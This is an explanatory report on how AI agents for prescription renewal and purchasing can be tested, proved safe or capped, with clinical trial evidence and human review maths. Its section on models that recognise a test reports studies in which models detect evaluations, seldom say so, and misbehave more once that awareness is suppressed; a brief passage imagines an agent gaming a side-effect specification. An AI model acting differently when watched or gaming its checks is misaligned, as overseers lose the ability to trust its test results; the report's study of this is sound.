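*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. One assumption is that the people in the test resemble the people who will use the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent harms one in 1,000 patients with kidney disease and one in 100,000 of the others. If 2% of the test patients have kidney disease, the agent harms about 3 in 100,000 patients overall. At a clinic where 30% of patients have it, the same agent harms about 31 in 100,000. A purchasing agent could have the same problem if testers used suppliers with standard terms and a manufacturer later uses it to buy from suppliers with unusual ones.

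Updates are a further problem because the test results apply only to the old version. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car would need if it got new software after driving 69 million miles without a death. It must drive another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, and 170 million if she is only 80% sure, which is more than the old version needed. Even a fix for a known error can introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody can put a limit on how much worse a bad fix might make the system.

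Adversaries can seek out the cases where an agent fails, so a failure that is rare in testing may become common in use. If one supplier in 10,000 happens to use wording that makes the purchasing agent overlook a five-year renewal, dishonest suppliers who learn the wording can put it in every quote.

Every copy of an agent can share the same error, so a low average failure rate could mean a few scattered injuries, or many in a single week if a new drug interaction matters that week.

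Adding a second AI system to check the first helps less than their separate miss rates suggest, because both can miss the same cases. Two systems that each miss 1% of dangerous renewals would together miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. If neither AI system can see the patient's kidney test, the second may miss every case that the first missed, leaving the combined miss rate at 1%.

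### Models that recognise a test

Many language models can tell when someone is testing them. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think tank briefing, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. What a model writes is therefore a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models instead and found that all of them represent tests and real use differently.

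It is less clear how much this changes what models do. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute also found that models that mention a test look safer than they are.

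Knecht and colleagues, however, found that a model's behaviour changes little when it says it is in a test (cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, but it examined the effect on behaviour in depth in just one model. The effect probably varies a lot between models and tasks. These studies mostly used safety benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about how a model would handle a routine prescription refill.

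Where the effect does exist, a larger test doesn't remove it. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results reflect that strategy, and thirty thousand clean cases may show only how the agent behaves in tests. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, wants evaluators to have access to models' internals so that they can detect and counter this. For a renewal agent, the company can also do something simpler and run it on real requests, in the normal software, while doctors make the actual decisions. The agent then has far fewer clues that it is being tested.

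### Why agreement with doctors is not a harm rate

Companies often report an agent's rate of agreement with doctors because they can measure it quickly. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 prescription renewals and agree with the reviewing doctor on 990. In its ten disagreements, the first agent sent patients to a doctor when the reviewer would have renewed the drug, so those patients lost some time. The second agent renewed a drug for ten patients whose kidneys could not tolerate it. Both agents score 99%, but over 100,000 renewals at the same rates, the first agent's disagreements would seriously harm nobody, while the second's could harm 1,000 people.

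Patients may also be harmed in some of the 990 cases where the agent and doctors agree, as with the missing kidney test. An agent that agrees with doctors less often could even be safer, if it disagrees because it is more cautious or catches their mistakes.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as strokes. Kaur notes that a surrogate supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. To use agreement as a surrogate for patient safety, someone would have to show that agents with higher agreement injure fewer patients.

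A high agreement rate doesn't reduce the number of cases needed either. Doctronic's 99.2% agreement rate came from 500 telehealth visits, so there were about four disagreements. Even if investigators had followed up all 500 patients and found no serious harm, the upper bound on the harm rate would still be 0.6%, or 600 patients in 100,000.

### What staged release adds

If the agent needs more cases than anyone can test in advance, the company can release it to a few patients, watch what happens and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this practice into a statistical method. The method calculates how much longer the system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed level, rather than trying to prove a tiny failure rate. This period, called the confidence horizon,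 gets longer as the system continues to run safely.

Littlewood and Strigini's simpler formula implies that after 30,000 clean renewals, there is roughly a 90% chance that the next 3,300 will also be clean. Those 3,300 renewals would take more than three months at 1,000 a month, but only ten days if the company expanded to 10,000 a month. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend controlling how fast a fleet grows, so that the number of new cases doesn't exceed what the evidence supports.

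This only works if someone notices the failures. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept some uncertainty at release if later feedback will reliably and quickly reduce it. A car crash is obvious, but kidney damage may appear months after a renewal, at a hospital that doesn't know an AI agent was involved. A company that counts those months as free of harm will expand too early. It needs to follow patients through hospital records or repeat blood tests for long enough to detect such damage before it counts their renewals as safe.

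Staged release also collects evidence from people who are already exposed to the risk. While a doctor approves each prescription renewal before it goes out, the agent is still being tested, because the doctor can stop a mistake. Once the doctor only reviews renewals afterwards, the agent is in use. Results from this stage can support a guarantee for later patients, but the first patients have to rely on earlier evidence.

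A manufacturer can accept that risk more easily because it chooses the risk and can keep it small. It could cap the purchasing agent's first few hundred orders at $500 each, check every invoice, and raise the cap if the invoices are correct. It should still have someone read the terms, since an unwanted automatic renewal may not show up on an invoice for a year.

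## Can an agent's behaviour be proved safe or held within fixed limits?

A proof, unlike a test, covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to try. A fixed limit guarantees less, because the agent will still sometimes be wrong, but it restricts what the agent can do when that happens.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose pairing an AI system with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. Both results depend on the world model being right.

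For an insulin pump, the world model could be a set of equations for how food and insulin change blood glucose. The specification could be that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, the usual target range. The verifier would have to show that the pump's doses keep glucose in that range. Without the world model, a verifier could check only the software's output, such as whether a dose exceeds five units, and not the dose's effect on the patient.

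The verifier must approve every output before it takes effect, so the AI system can be a language model that nobody understands. This is a big advantage because nobody has to explain why the model chose a dose.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part. World models range from none, through simulators learned from data, to models that experts have audited or that provably follow from the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven levels, starting with no guarantee and informal testing, and only the top three give a strong guarantee. The paper also sketches a medical diagnosis agent. Its specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model is "a model of the human body". This is a research goal, and a computer could not yet check anything against it.

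### A proof about insulin

The plan works much better for a narrow task. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, and many wear a glucose sensor and a pump. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, designed a controller for the pump and proved that it keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL without anyone announcing meals to it. Their world model is a standard set of three equations. The main one is:

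dG/dt = −S·G − X·(G + B) + D

B is the patient's normal glucose level, and G is how far her current level is above or below it. S is her body's own tendency to return to normal, X is the current effect of insulin, and D is the glucose arriving from food. The other two equations describe how insulin builds up in the blood and then takes effect.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose glucose reaches 180 for the first time. The controller is designed to command the full insulin effect at that point. The theorem assumes that this effect, even with the worst permitted errors, removes glucose faster than the largest permitted meal adds it. Glucose must therefore be falling, so it cannot have just risen to the limit. At the lower limit of 70, the controller commands no insulin effect, and the body must raise glucose faster than any insulin still active lowers it, because a pump cannot remove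 insulin it has already delivered.

The theorem assumes that:

- the three equations correctly describe the patient's body;
- four properties of her body, such as how fast she clears insulin, stay within known ranges;
- food never adds glucose faster than a stated maximum;
- the controller's estimates of her glucose and insulin are never wrong by more than a stated amount;
- she starts within the safe range, and the controller's settings satisfy six inequalities, one of which requires a powerful enough pump.

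Some of these assumptions are doubtful. The equations treat insulin from the pump as entering the blood at once, but a real pump delivers it under the skin, where it takes hours to absorb fully. Exercise lowers glucose, but the equations have no term for it and account for it only as far as its effect fits within the permitted ranges. Singh and colleagues also set the maximum estimation error at three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in 370 exceeds that maximum.

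The simulations show how much the first assumption matters. In 300 runs with virtual patients who obeyed the three equations, glucose always stayed in range, even when meals and the patients' bodies varied. Singh and colleagues then tried the controller on a more realistic simulator that tracks 13 quantities. With three meals a day, six virtual patients spent 93.4% of the time in range. Their glucose was too high the rest of the time and never too low. This is a good result, since the clinical target is only 70%, but it is below the 100% in the theorem. The proof is valid only for the simpler body described by the three equations.

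Another kind of proof concerns the software. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin system that seven people have used. In a popular open-source system, the function that calculates doses has 1,192 lines of code and 90 branches. Venugopalan and colleagues rewrote it in 25 lines and proved the new code correct. They assume that the programming language's type system is sound and nobody has tampered with the operating system, the glucose sensor or the pump hardware.

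A correct program can still apply a formula that doesn't suit the patient. GlucOS therefore compares how the patient's glucose should respond with the sensor readings, and treats a mismatch as a sign of a potentially catastrophic failure. This check is a useful addition to any proof about the body because it can reveal that the proof's world model is no longer accurate.

### Objections to guaranteed safety

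Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define. A designer can specify something measurable instead, but a capable system may then meet the specification without preventing the harm. For example, if an agent that renews prescriptions were required to keep the number of patients reporting side effects low, it could do so by asking about side effects less clearly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that narrow systems need only narrow specifications, that a specification can be stricter than necessary, and that people using other approaches to safety also have to state what they want. The first reply is convincing for insulin, although somebody still has to choose the safe range, and mathematics can't settle which range is right. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) used 4 to 16 millimoles per litre, or about 72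 to 288 mg/dL, because low glucose is more dangerous than high glucose and a short rise after meals is tolerable. A controller that lets glucose reach 250 mg/dL after dinner meets that specification but violates the one that Singh and colleagues used.

A second problem is building an accurate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that engineers may be unable to write accurate models of people or the world economy by hand, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound models of this kind as still hard to build. One reply is that the guarantee can account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification will do so in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. An insulin controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one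 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 97% for one day but only 42% for 30 days. Accounting for model error can therefore leave a guarantee too weak to satisfy any regulator.

Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down where a regulator can challenge them. A doctor could look at the insulin equations and notice that they leave out exercise. The same gap would be much harder to find in a table of test scores.

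For contracts, a designer can sometimes avoid modelling the market. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by everything they might do, without predicting what they will do. A verifier could assume that suppliers might offer any price and any terms, and still prove that the purchasing agent never sends an order above $10,000. This approach could not prove that the agent gets a fair price, because that depends on what other suppliers would have charged.

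Another objection, from computer science, is that no checker can decide for every agent whether it will ever send a forbidden order. If such a checker existed, it could also decide whether any computer program finishes. Someone could build an agent that runs the program privately and sends a forbidden order only if the program finishes, then use the checker on that agent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide whether every program finishes. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

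These results rule out a checker that gives the right answer for all programs, but proofs about particular programs, such as the 25 lines in GlucOS, remain possible. A verifier may also reject whatever it cannot prove safe, though it will then reject some safe agents too. Developers can write software with the proof in mind.

### Whether proof is still the hard part

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has tried to put the idea into practice through a programme called *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's web page lists a budget of £59 million. In early 2024, ARIA originally planned to show advanced AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

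The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA had cancelled a strand of machine-learning research because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan mentions medical devices only as a possible later field, and the programme ends in 2027. One existing project is closer to contracting. It models pharmaceutical supply chains, after interviews with more than 80 people who work in them.

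ARIA made these changes because AI was improving faster than it had expected, and AI has since become very good at proof. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43 million lines in 24 days. Two months earlier, Anthropic had started a similar project on Fermat's Last Theorem. It took eleven days, and people wrote only one line of the formal proof, the statement of the theorem.

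That line is the specification, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Nobody can write a comparable line for "this renewal will not harm this patient". Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over proof, because people will still have to check these. This seems right for the ordinary software around an agent. It is now practical for a company to verify a dosing function or a spending limit, and the difficult part is deciding what the function should do. Easier checking would also help Singh and colleagues, who published a conventional written proof. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record of its theorem, which experts had studied for decades. But the equations behind the insulin theorem leave out exercise, and a computer check of the proof would not correct that.

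It is still difficult to prove that an AI model itself is safe. Ammann warns that a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may be out of reach. She hopes instead to train certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and that guarantee stability once checked. It would be even harder to prove that a language model understands a patient's free-text answers, because someone must first define what counts as understanding them. In practice, most deployers will leave the model unproved and put verified software between it and the outside world.

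### How fixed limits work

A spending cap is easy to enforce because the software needs to know only the size of the order. For a prescription it also has to know facts about the patient, and the agent might get those wrong or invent them. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a way to handle this and provides a working prototype. The agent can plan however it likes, but it has no power to carry out certain actions. To prescribe a drug, it must go through a gateway:

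1. The agent declares what it wants to do. The gateway replies with a random identification number for that request and a list of the checks it requires.
2. The agent collects the results from independent sources, such as the patient's record, a drug-interaction service and a register of licences. Each source signs its result digitally, together with the identification number and an expiry time.
3. The gateway confirms that every result is present, genuine, current and tied to this request. It then applies a fixed rule to the facts.
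4. If the rule permits the action, the gateway carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The agent cannot forge a drug-interaction result that shows no problems, because it doesn't have the key the checking service uses to sign results. It also cannot reuse last month's result or another patient's.

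Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several ways this can still go wrong. A signature proves that a source made a statement, but the statement may be false. The facts can change before the result expires. An agent might also pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each permitted. The rule itself may be wrong too. The sample rule for prescribing checks drug interactions, licences and the patient's age, but not kidney function, so it would allow lisinopril for the woman with failing kidneys. A hospital could fix this by requiring a signed kidney test result from the past 30 days.

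*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) focuses on how to combine such checks. Its "runtime assurance contract" is a set of rules for software, not a legal agreement. It is a formal schema and, as Zabolotnii states, not an implemented safety guarantee. It specifies what the agent may do alone, which components it may use, what evidence it must record, when a qualified human must be available, and which checks, or "gates", are mandatory. The agent may act only if acting is its next permitted step and every gate returns "pass". A failed or unknown result blocks the action.

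Zabolotnii gives the example of an agent preparing a medication order. The patient's medication list is out of date, so the order fails one gate and the agent must fetch a new list. The next gate requires a qualified clinician, so the agent passes the order to one. If no clinician is free before the deadline, the order waits and never goes out by default. An approval lapses if the order or the patient's data change afterwards.

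The alternative is to add up risk signals and act if the total is low enough. One software vendor's introductory example blocks a message when a weighted score reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 by itself, so it isn't blocked. Similarly, an agent treating a patient could act despite a dangerous kidney result if the patient's other answers were all reassuring.

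Zabolotnii tested both methods on 174 constructed cases in which an AI agent wanted to change a file. With its published example weights, the scoring rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After he tuned it with hindsight, it matched the gates on every case, so scoring can work if any single danger is enough to reach the threshold. The gates did much worse on new cases written by another company's AI model, which had not seen the gates. They let through 35 of 79 faults because no gate checked for those faults, so the strict rule for combining gates made no difference. The results are weak evidence about medicine because all the cases were synthetic coding cases, but the missing kidney check is the same kind of error.

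### What a cap does for a contract

Suppose a manufacturer ensures that no contract its agent accepts can cost more than $10,000, including renewals and cancellation fees. Suppose also that the agent handled 300 test orders without an error, which puts its chance of accepting a bad contract at no more than about 1%. If good contracts lose nothing, the expected loss per contract is at most about 1% of $10,000, or $100. Even if the tests were misleading and every contract is bad, each one still loses at most $10,000. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need to establish a failure rate of one in a million.

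The total can still be large if many copies of the agent fail together. Suppose N = 500 manufacturers rent the same agent and each uses it for one contract a week. The expected total loss is at most NpC, or $50,000 a week, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, about five contracts go wrong in a typical week, and the total loss exceeds $100,000 in only about 1% of weeks. But if the same supplier wording causes every copy to make the same mistake at once, then in 1% of weeks all 500 contracts are bad and the loss is NC, or $5 million.

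Each manufacturer still loses only $10,000, which it may be able to afford. The vendor or insurer that promised to compensate them all must pay $5 million in one week. Anyone selling such a promise should consider the combined loss, NC, as well as the average.

One company that runs many copies can also set a shared budget, so that its total loss stays below a known sum even if many copies fail together. A cap on each order isn't enough, because an agent could place 200 orders overnight. The software has to reserve the money before each order goes out, or two copies could spend the same last $10,000. Neither kind of cap limits the loss from a refusal, such as when a production line stops because the agent didn't buy any boxes.

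### Why medicine has no simple cap

The closest medical equivalent is a maximum dose, and for insulin it works fairly well. GlucOS lets a neural network predict a rise in glucose and give insulin early. Ordinary software compares the network's total dose over the past three hours with that of a simpler, more cautious formula. If the network's total is higher by more than the background insulin the patient needs for three hours, the software cuts the network's doses. For someone who needs one unit of background insulin an hour, the limit is three extra units. If the predicted meal never comes, the glucose that the patient's body keeps producing should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

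Venugopalan and colleagues accept that the patient's glucose may still drop too low. But the danger grows with the amount of a single drug, and a sensor measures its effect every five minutes, so limiting the amount also limits the harm.

A $10,000 cap on a contract limits the possible loss to that amount, but a prescription within a dose limit can still cause permanent injury or death. Software that enforces a 40-milligram maximum for lisinopril would approve an ordinary 10-milligram dose for a woman who is pregnant or whose kidneys are failing, even though the drug itself is wrong for her. The expected harm is still the failure rate multiplied by the worst outcome, and since the dose limit doesn't make that outcome small, the failure rate has to be very low.

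A useful limit for lisinopril would therefore depend on whether the drug suits the patient, as the signed kidney result does. A hospital could let the agent issue a short supply to untested patients while they get tested, so that they aren't left without medicine. That would limit how long they take a drug that may be wrong for them, though a few weeks of lisinopril could still seriously harm a patient whose potassium is already high.

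## How often do medical AI systems make serious errors, and does a doctor's approval catch them?

Even with a dose limit, a prescription can cause serious harm, so a medical agent's safety depends on how often it makes serious errors and how many of them someone catches in time. Exam scores are a poor measure of either, since a model can list every side effect of lisinopril and still fail to ask for a kidney test.

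### How often AI advice could cause severe harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that measures potential harm directly. They took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and altered details to protect the patients' identities. For each case they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated how much each of the 4,249 actions would help or hurt the patient. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it that way.

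The AI systems then wrote a plan for each case. If a doctor had followed the plans exactly, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases would have carried a risk of severe harm, depending on the system. Four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering did better than the general-purpose language models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Across all the systems, more than 80% of severe errors were errors of omission, meaning failures to do something the patient needed. Errors of commission, which are harmful actions, were less common. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to a cancer drug. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving the next infusion at a slower rate, which would be an error of commission. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put the infusion on hold and referred her to an allergist.

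A doctor's approval is a weaker safeguard against omissions than against wrong recommendations. A doctor who sees the wrong drug on the screen can reject it, but if the plan leaves out a kidney test, she has to notice that it is missing.

The percentages are not injury rates. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, so an agent should do better on routine renewals. The automatic grader also often counted a step as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up that a doctor might add without prompting. But every system did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details that should have made no difference, and real medical records are full of such details. They tested the models up to June 2026, so newer ones may make fewer errors.

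### Trials with real patients

In Nairobi, a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed that the child had a heart defect. Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed the sound and sent the child home. She credits AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes as they work.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that then used OpenAI's GPT-4o, over 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health. The tool shows a red alert when it detects a safety-critical problem. The clinician must read the alert but makes the decision. Independent doctors who rated notes from the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Several of the researchers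 worked for Penda or OpenAI.

A randomised trial at the same company gave a less encouraging result. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Experts again rated the AI group's notes as better, but the trial did not show a clear improvement in patients' health.

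Reviewers found no serious injury or death caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE before an appointment. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if she saw a risk of harm. No doctor had to stop a chat, but with only 100 chats, the true share that need stopping could still be up to 3%. The supervisors did correct or add to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

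AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Doctors who did not know who wrote each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinic doctors', but they rated AMIE's less practical and less cost-effective. Patients never received treatment based on AMIE's plans.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested an agent that helps patients prepare for appointments. Clinicians rated 93.7% of its sessions as safe at every step, compared with 96.4% in the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The agent's other sessions, about one in 16, may not have harmed anyone, but that rate would be far too high for an agent that prescribes.

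*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) objects that such trials exclude the patients for whom a mistake would matter most. The AMIE study accepted only patients whom clinic staff had judged not to need emergency care, and excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. This was sensible for a first trial, but it means the results cannot show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. The paper also cites a review of 4,609 studies of medical language models, only 19 of which were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

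In all of these trials, a clinician still decided on the treatment. No trial published in 2026 seems to have measured harm from an agent that treats patients without prior approval. A 2023 trial described in Medical Economics, a trade magazine, came closer. In it, a voice-based AI adjusted the insulin doses of people with type 2 diabetes. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted the dose. As with the insulin pump, the task involved one drug whose effect patients can measure at home.

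### How often clinicians make mistakes without AI

Human clinicians make many mistakes too. Judging by Korom and colleagues' figures, clinicians without AI Consult made a diagnostic error in about a third of the rated visits and a treatment error in more than half. Many of these errors were probably minor, since very few patients had a treatment failure in the later trial.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked clinicians' work more directly in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans. A doctor then examined and treated the same patients and judged the health workers' plans. The doctors found at least one error in 64% of the plans, and a risk of permanent harm or death in 8.6%. Omissions were again more common. About 38% of plans left out a drug the patient needed, while 21%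 included a wrong or unnecessary one.

These rates are higher than the clinics' patients would normally face. The health workers said they would have referred 77% of the patients to a doctor if they had not been in the study, and they had less information than the doctors who judged them. But in many places a health worker is the only clinician available. An AI agent that would be unacceptable in Boston might still improve care in those places, provided someone compares its harm with that of the care people get now.

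### Surgical robots

Physical treatment is much further from unsupervised use. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their robot SRT-H clipped and cut the duct and artery, a central part of gallbladder removal, on eight pig gallbladders. It corrected its own mistakes and succeeded all eight times without a human taking over.

The gallbladders had already been removed from the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. In a patient, the robot would also have to reach the gallbladder, separate it from the liver and cope with scarring or inflammation. Eight successes in eight attempts are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. Another robot, STAR, stitched together the intestines of living pigs in 2022 under a surgeon's supervision, but that is a different operation and does not show that SRT-H could work in a living animal.

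Before SRT-H could operate on people, it would need to complete the whole operation in living animals many times, including when something goes wrong. More varied training may help. *SurgVIL* (2026), for example, trains surgical robots on openly available videos of operations. But approval will be a weaker safeguard than it is for prescriptions, because a surgeon supervising a robot may have a second or two to stop it from cutting the wrong duct, while a doctor can take an hour over a renewal.

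### What happens when doctors see wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found the bias in aviation, medicine and the military and attributed it to limited attention. People with several things to watch spend less time on the one that is usually right, so telling them to be careful may not help much. Language models may make the problem worse because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones.

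*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these, but gave up a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. There were too few cases for a proper statistical test.

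Doctors did better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 readings, equal to a tenth of the AI's errors, a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting a wrong answer. But the pathologists could check the tissue image themselves, while a doctor approving a renewal often has no such evidence.

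Asking an AI to explain its advice may not be enough for doctors to spot bad reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem.

The health workers in Kano also filtered advice poorly, although Abaluck and colleagues had trained them to treat the AI's feedback as potentially flawed and adopt only what they agreed with. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but chose the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than chance. They reported an AI error in 0.5% of visits, and in 95% they said the AI helped them give better care. So a reviewer's confidence in the AI is weak evidence that she is catching its mistakes.

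Reviewing is harder when errors are rare. Suppose one proposed renewal in 500 is dangerous. A doctor who reviews 50 a day will see a dangerous one about every ten working days, after approving hundreds of good ones. If she misses it, she may never find out, so she has little chance to learn from the mistake. At five minutes each, the 50 reviews take more than four hours. If the company allows her one minute each, she can read the agent's summary but probably not the patient's record, and the summary will not include anything the agent overlooked.

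### How much harm remains after approval

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent would seriously harm 200 patients in every 100,000 renewals if nobody checked its work. If e is that rate of harm and c is the share of dangerous renewals that a doctor catches, the rate that remains is:

e × (1 − c)

A doctor who catches 90% of the errors reduces the number of patients harmed from 200 to 20. That is still twice the limit of one in 10,000 that the regulator set in the earlier example. To meet the limit, the doctor would have to catch 95%.

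The catch rate is also lower if the doctor and the agent are missing the same information. Suppose that 100 of the 200 dangerous renewals are for patients with failing kidneys, and neither the agent nor the doctor has their kidney test results. The doctor misses all of these and catches 90% of the rest, so 110 patients come to harm. More careful review would prevent at most ten of those injuries, while kidney tests could prevent up to 100.

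Doctors also sometimes stop renewals that were fine. Let w be the share of safe renewals that the doctor wrongly blocks, and h the share of those patients who come to serious harm because they go without the drug. The total is then:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w × h

If the doctor blocks 1% of safe renewals and 2% of the affected patients are seriously harmed as a result, review adds about 20 serious injuries per 100,000 renewals. The table shows the effect in three cases.

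| Serious harm per 100,000 renewals | No review | Dangerous renewals the doctor misses | Safe renewals the doctor blocks | Total with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor catches 90% | 200 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Doctor cannot see half of the dangers | 200 | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| Much safer agent, doctor catches 90% | 10 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

In the last case, the doctor catches nine of the ten dangerous renewals but still doubles the harm. Approval is therefore most valuable when the agent makes many mistakes and the doctor has information the agent lacks. As agents improve, review can become useless or harmful unless doctors learn to overrule fewer good decisions.

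For the same reason, a high catch rate is not enough to justify an approval step. A hospital would also need to know how often its doctors block safe treatment and what happens to those patients. That is much harder to find out than the catch rate, because the patients may go elsewhere for care.

### Evidence that doctors override good advice

Doctors reject a lot of sound advice. Agweyu and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The experts rated about 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. If the clinicians had followed every alert, they would have acted on some bad advice but corrected many more of their own mistakes.

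Wu and colleagues found something similar in a randomised study of 101 American doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without. The doctors scored higher when they had access to the AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out the AI's good recommendations. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans they wrote or the answers the AI gave them. Doctors and AI systems evidently make different mistakes, so combining their work well could produce better plans than either produces alone.

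In three earlier trials that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than AI alone, even where the AI improved their work. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also warns that what a clinician tells an AI system can lead it to accurate or harmful recommendations.

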